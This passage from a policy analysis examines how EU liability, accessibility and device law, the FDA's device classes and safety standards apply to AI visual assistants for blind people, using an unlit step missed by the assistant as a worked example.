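A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. Under the new rules, it cannot use this defense if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose an app correctly announces glass doors until its maker installs a more heavily compressed model, which misses them. The maker could not defend itself by showing that the original version worked. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists,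 so a claim would need to show more than that a phone model is less accurate than a cloud model.

A claim would often be hard to prove, especially if the phone kept no record of the error. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules help users who have no access to the model, but the original picture can't be used as evidence if it no longer exists.

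A maker can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense looks weak if a model misses stairs in dim light, since a small test set would reveal a high miss rate. It would be stronger if the model missed a new kind of street furniture that no tester had thought of.

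Another open question is whether a wrong description counts as a defective product or only as information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that wrong health advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books. But a visual assistant's software generates the description from the user's own picture, so a court would probably treat an error as a fault in the software. The new directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who only bought the wrong soup would have no claim.

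### Accessibility law

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many consumer products and services to be usable by people with disabilities. These include smartphones and their operating systems, banking, e-books and online shops. A phone has to work with assistive technology, and a website that sells subscriptions to a visual assistant has to work with screen readers.

The Act does not require an assistant's descriptions to be accurate. An app with perfectly labeled buttons, adjustable speech and full screen-reader support could comply and still identify peaches as pears. But the Act may reduce the need for such apps. For example, a ticket machine that speaks its options gives a blind traveler the exact text, which a camera app would have to read through glare.

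### The FDA's classes and change plans

The FDA's category for "electronic vision aids", which long predates generative AI, covers powered devices that turn images into sound or touch for people with impaired vision. The FDA places these aids in class I, the lowest-risk of its three classes, and their makers do not normally need to apply to the agency before selling them. Glasses that detect obstacles could therefore be sold in the US without the FDA having seen their error rate.

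The FDA exempts most class I devices from its rules on design, but not those automated by software, so their makers must test whether the design meets users' needs and keep records of the tests. They must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning about them.

The exemption from applying does not cover a device whose basic technology differs from that of earlier devices in the category. Older aids turned an image into tones or vibrations and left the user to interpret them, while a VLM interprets the scene itself and can report a door that isn't there. The FDA decides whether that difference is great enough to rule out the exemption, so a careful maker would ask before relying on it.

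The FDA has set stricter requirements for at least one kind of camera aid, a device that converts camera images into electrical patterns on the tongue. In 2015 it placed this kind of device in class II and required clinical testing. It describes such devices as additions to a cane or guide dog.

Two less strict FDA policies could apply to apps, but neither fits vision aids well. The general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, covers low-risk products that support a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep trackers, rather than products that compensate for blindness. The agency also chooses not to enforce its rules on some software that meets the definition of a device but poses little risk. An app that reads menus might qualify, but one that tells users when a road is clear would be much harder to call low-risk.

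For devices that do need an application, the FDA can approve future changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. A plan for obstacle-detecting glasses might let the maker release a smaller model without applying again if it missed no more steps than the old one in a fixed test that included dim light. A change outside the plan's limits might need a new application.

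This approach suits compressed models because it requires the company to choose its test before seeing the result. But makers of class I devices normally submit no application, so they wouldn't normally get such a plan approved. They can update the model after their own checks, and the FDA might learn of a bad update only through injury reports.

### What standards would ask about an unlit step

Following a standard is a recognized way for companies to meet legal duties, although they can usually choose another. Four standards are relevant when a model fails to detect a step down in the dark, and each treats that failure differently.

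ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices. The maker lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk, and keeps collecting evidence after sale. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. To reduce risk, it should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as an alarm, and last add warnings in the manual.

An invented example shows what such an estimate could include. Suppose 10,000 cane users each encounter two steps down a day, or 7.3 million a year altogether. The cane misses one step in 1,000, and one in ten of those misses leads to an injury:

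without glasses: 7,300,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 730 injuries a year

with glasses that miss one step in ten: 730 × 0.1 = 73 injuries a year

If users come to trust the glasses and sweep the cane less carefully, so that it misses one step in 100, the total rises back to 730 and the glasses no longer prevent any injuries. The calculation also assumes that the cane and the glasses fail independently. The standard does not supply these numbers, but a maker who follows it has to justify its estimates. The maker should make a separate estimate for unlit steps if the glasses miss them more often.

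IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. It sorts software by the worst harm a failure could contribute to, and requires more documentation where death or serious injury is possible. Makers must track components they did not develop under this process and check the suppliers' lists of known faults. These checks help protect against the faulty chip routines that developers reported on Macs and iPhones.

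The standard helps less with rare inputs because it focuses on whether software meets its written requirements. If the requirement is "detect steps" and the test includes only well-lit ones, the software can pass even if it misses steps in poor light. A better requirement would specify the lighting, the distance and the highest acceptable miss rate.

ISO 21856 sets general requirements and tests for assistive products, including their strength, surface temperature and instructions. Its tests would help reveal glasses that overheat or break when dropped. The standard covers everything from walking frames to reading aids, so it has no test of whether an AI description is correct.

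ISO 21448 comes from the car industry and deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera can work perfectly and still fail to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The standard calls such circumstances "triggering conditions". It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and directs engineers to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and not yet identified.

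For the unlit step, engineers would list darkness, patterned carpet and a tilted camera as possible triggers, test them alone and together, then search for others on real walks. This method is the closest match to the problem of rare inputs, but the standard applies to road vehicles, and neither European device law nor the FDA requires makers of visual assistants to use it. Makers could still adopt the method within their ISO 14971 process.

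### One missed step, three products

Suppose a blind man falls down an unlit step that the product he was using did not report. The product could be obstacle-warning glasses sold as an aid, a phone app that describes scenes for blind people, or a general cloud assistant. This comparison of the three uses EU rules as they will apply to a product launched after 9 December 2026.

| | Glasses sold as an aid | Scene-description app for blind people | General cloud assistant |
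|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Yes | Probably | No |
| Testing before sale | Clinical evaluation; notified body from class IIa | Same rules, with a better case for class I | No clinical evaluation |
| Updates | Maker reassesses; notified body reviews substantial changes from class IIa | Same rules | Provider can change the model at any time |
| Incident reporting under device law | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, if a device | None |
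| Liability without proof of carelessness | Yes; preventing falls is the product's purpose | Yes; blind users' needs count | Yes; foreseeable use and warnings count |

The app is the least certain case. Microsoft seems to treat Seeing AI as a medical device in Europe. In the manual, it refers to a clinical evaluation and asks users to report serious incidents, and both terms come from the regulation. But another company could offer similar functions to both tourists and blind people and argue that its app is a general product.

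If the glasses or the app are medical devices, the maker may have to report the fall to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is "serious" if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health, so a near miss can qualify even if the man's cane kept him from falling.

The definition of an incident fits failures on rare inputs less well. It covers malfunctions, worsening performance and inadequate information from the maker, among other things. A model that has always missed unlit steps has not broken down or become worse, so its maker might say that it performed as designed. A regulator could reply that failing to announce a step is a malfunction in an obstacle detector, or that the instructions should have mentioned darkness. Clear guidance on whether such failures count as incidents would help, because the most serious silent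 failures may come from models that work as their makers intended.

The general assistant's provider has no such duty under device law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them, but it does not require providers to test whether the models recognize staircases. General consumer-safety law also requires makers to report serious accidents. That law clearly covers smart glasses sold in shops, but it is less clear whether it covers an assistant that exists only online.

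The provider of the general assistant can also replace the model overnight, whereas the glasses' maker has to reassess the risk first and may have to wait for its notified body. That delay protects users from a careless update but leaves a known fault in place for longer.

The man could claim compensation in all three cases. His case against the maker of the glasses would probably be the strongest, because the product was meant to warn of steps. Device makers need enough financial cover for possible claims. If a maker is based outside the EU and has not met its obligations, its representative in the EU is liable too. A small software company that sells a general app may have no insurance, so a successful claim against it could be worth little.

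In the United States, the glasses would probably be a class I device that the FDA had not reviewed. The app might be one too, but the general assistant would probably fall outside device law. US liability depends mostly on state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product.

### The case for stricter rules and the case for faster access

Supporters of stricter rules can argue that customers are poorly able to judge these products. Hong and Kacorri found that blind users often miss wrong labels, so a company whose product makes such mistakes may lose few customers. Outside assessors can check the product's answers against the pictures, and mandatory reporting can reveal patterns in accidents that each user sees as isolated bad luck.

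The current threshold also does not match risk well. A class I obstacle detector can go without outside assessment, even though failing to detect a drop could be fatal. Another argument is that the EU adopted its present device rules because of safety problems and insufficient data under a 1990s framework, according to MedTech Dive.

Opponents argue that the rules are already too burdensome for the safety they provide. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* links the proposed reform to heavy burdens, unpredictable rules and devices that patients cannot get. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that having to comply with both the device rules and the AI Act would delay products. Simmons & Simmons suggest that the AI Act may add little safety because device law already covers software. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock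 and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the 2026 changes mainly provided more time.

The cost per customer would be higher for small companies. If an assessment cost €200,000, a figure chosen for illustration, a company with 2,000 customers would need €100 from each to recover it, while a company with two million would need ten cents. Small makers of dedicated aids could leave the market, while large technology companies continued to offer general assistants that device law does not cover. Notified bodies may also lack capacity. Only 51 had been designated under the device rules by October 2025, and those that assess high-risk AI will have to apply for a further designation by 28 January 2028. The 2026 regulation gives small and medium-sized companies some relief through a simplified form for technical documents.

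Delay also harms users. Someone who lives alone and can't read their post without an app would gain little from a safer app that arrives two years later. If stricter rules apply only to products for blind people, companies may drop the word "blind" from their marketing and stop designing for blind users. Those users would then turn to general assistants, whose makers have fewer duties to test their products.

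The argument that existing device law is enough is stronger for class IIa products, which get an outside assessment, than for class I products, which usually don't. None of these commentators measures how many wrong descriptions an assessment prevents or how many blind people lose access because of one, so weighing the two is largely a matter of judgment. Legislators could avoid some of the conflict with a narrower rule requiring any company that promotes an assistant to blind people to publish its miss rates for a short list of hazards, in good and poor light, whatever the product's class. This would cost a small maker far less than a full outside assessment, and buyers could compare an offline model with a cloud service before relying on either.
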